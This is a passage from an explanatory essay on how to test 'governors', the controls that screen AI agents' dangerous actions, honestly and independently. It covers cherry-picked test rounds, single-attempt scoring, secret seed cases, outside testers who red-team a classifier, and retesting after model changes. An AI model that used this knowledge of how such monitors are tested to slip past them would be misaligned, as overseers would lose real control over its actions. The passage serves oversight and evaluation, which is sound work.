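The people best placed to test a governor usually want it to pass. An operator wants its agents to keep working, a vendor wants to sell its product, and a researcher wants a new design to succeed. Much of the published evidence on governors comes from these groups. Even honest testers can get results that are too favourable, because they choose the cases, decide what counts as a miss and can rerun the test after a bad result.

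Repeating a test can make a flawed governor look faultless if the operator reports only the best round. Suppose a governor misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. It has a 12 per cent chance of catching all 20 seeds in a set, but if the operator runs ten different sets, the chance of at least one perfect score is 73 per cent. To prevent such misleading results, someone should fix the number of seeds, the pass mark and the definition of a miss before the test starts, and the operator should report every round.

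*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. The study gave AI agents written procedures for handling healthcare cases and measured how many they completed correctly. With one set of instructions, the agents succeeded on 84 per cent of requests for treatment approval when the system could select from five attempts, but on 68 per cent with a single attempt, which the paper treats as the stricter measure. Only the single attempt matters for a governor, because a deletion it wrongly allows happens before it can try again.

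A separate team within the company is an improvement if it doesn't report to the manager responsible for the agents. An outside tester is more independent and may notice what insiders take for granted, as Periculo did with the default settings of Microsoft's toolkit. The tester should choose the seeds and keep them secret, as Apollo Research did with some of its attacks on Claude Code's classifier.

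Outside testers, however, may not know which branches matter or what a normal refund looks like, so approvers may recognise their seeded cases. To help, the operator's staff can propose several hundred cases, and the tester can secretly select some and add others. The operator's engineers can check in advance that every proposed case is harmless, and agree safe targets with the tester for the added cases.

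The tester also needs to see how the governor works. In a reply to the forum post, Remy Wehrung argued that a governor nobody can inspect only moves the opacity from the model to its supervisor, and preferred open-source tools for this reason. Publishing every rule could help people evade them, but a company can show its rules to a tester in confidence.

Even an honest and independent test result can go out of date. In Johnson and Naimi's study, a general procedure raised success on treatment approvals from 24 to 40 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8, but had almost no effect with some other leading models. The study had only 25 cases, so the 95 per cent interval for the 40 per cent figure runs from 23 to 59 per cent. The procedure was an instruction in the agent's prompt rather than a governor, but a governor's performance may also depend on the model. A tester's report should therefore name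 the versions of the agent, the governor and its rules, and the operator should order a new test when any of them changes.
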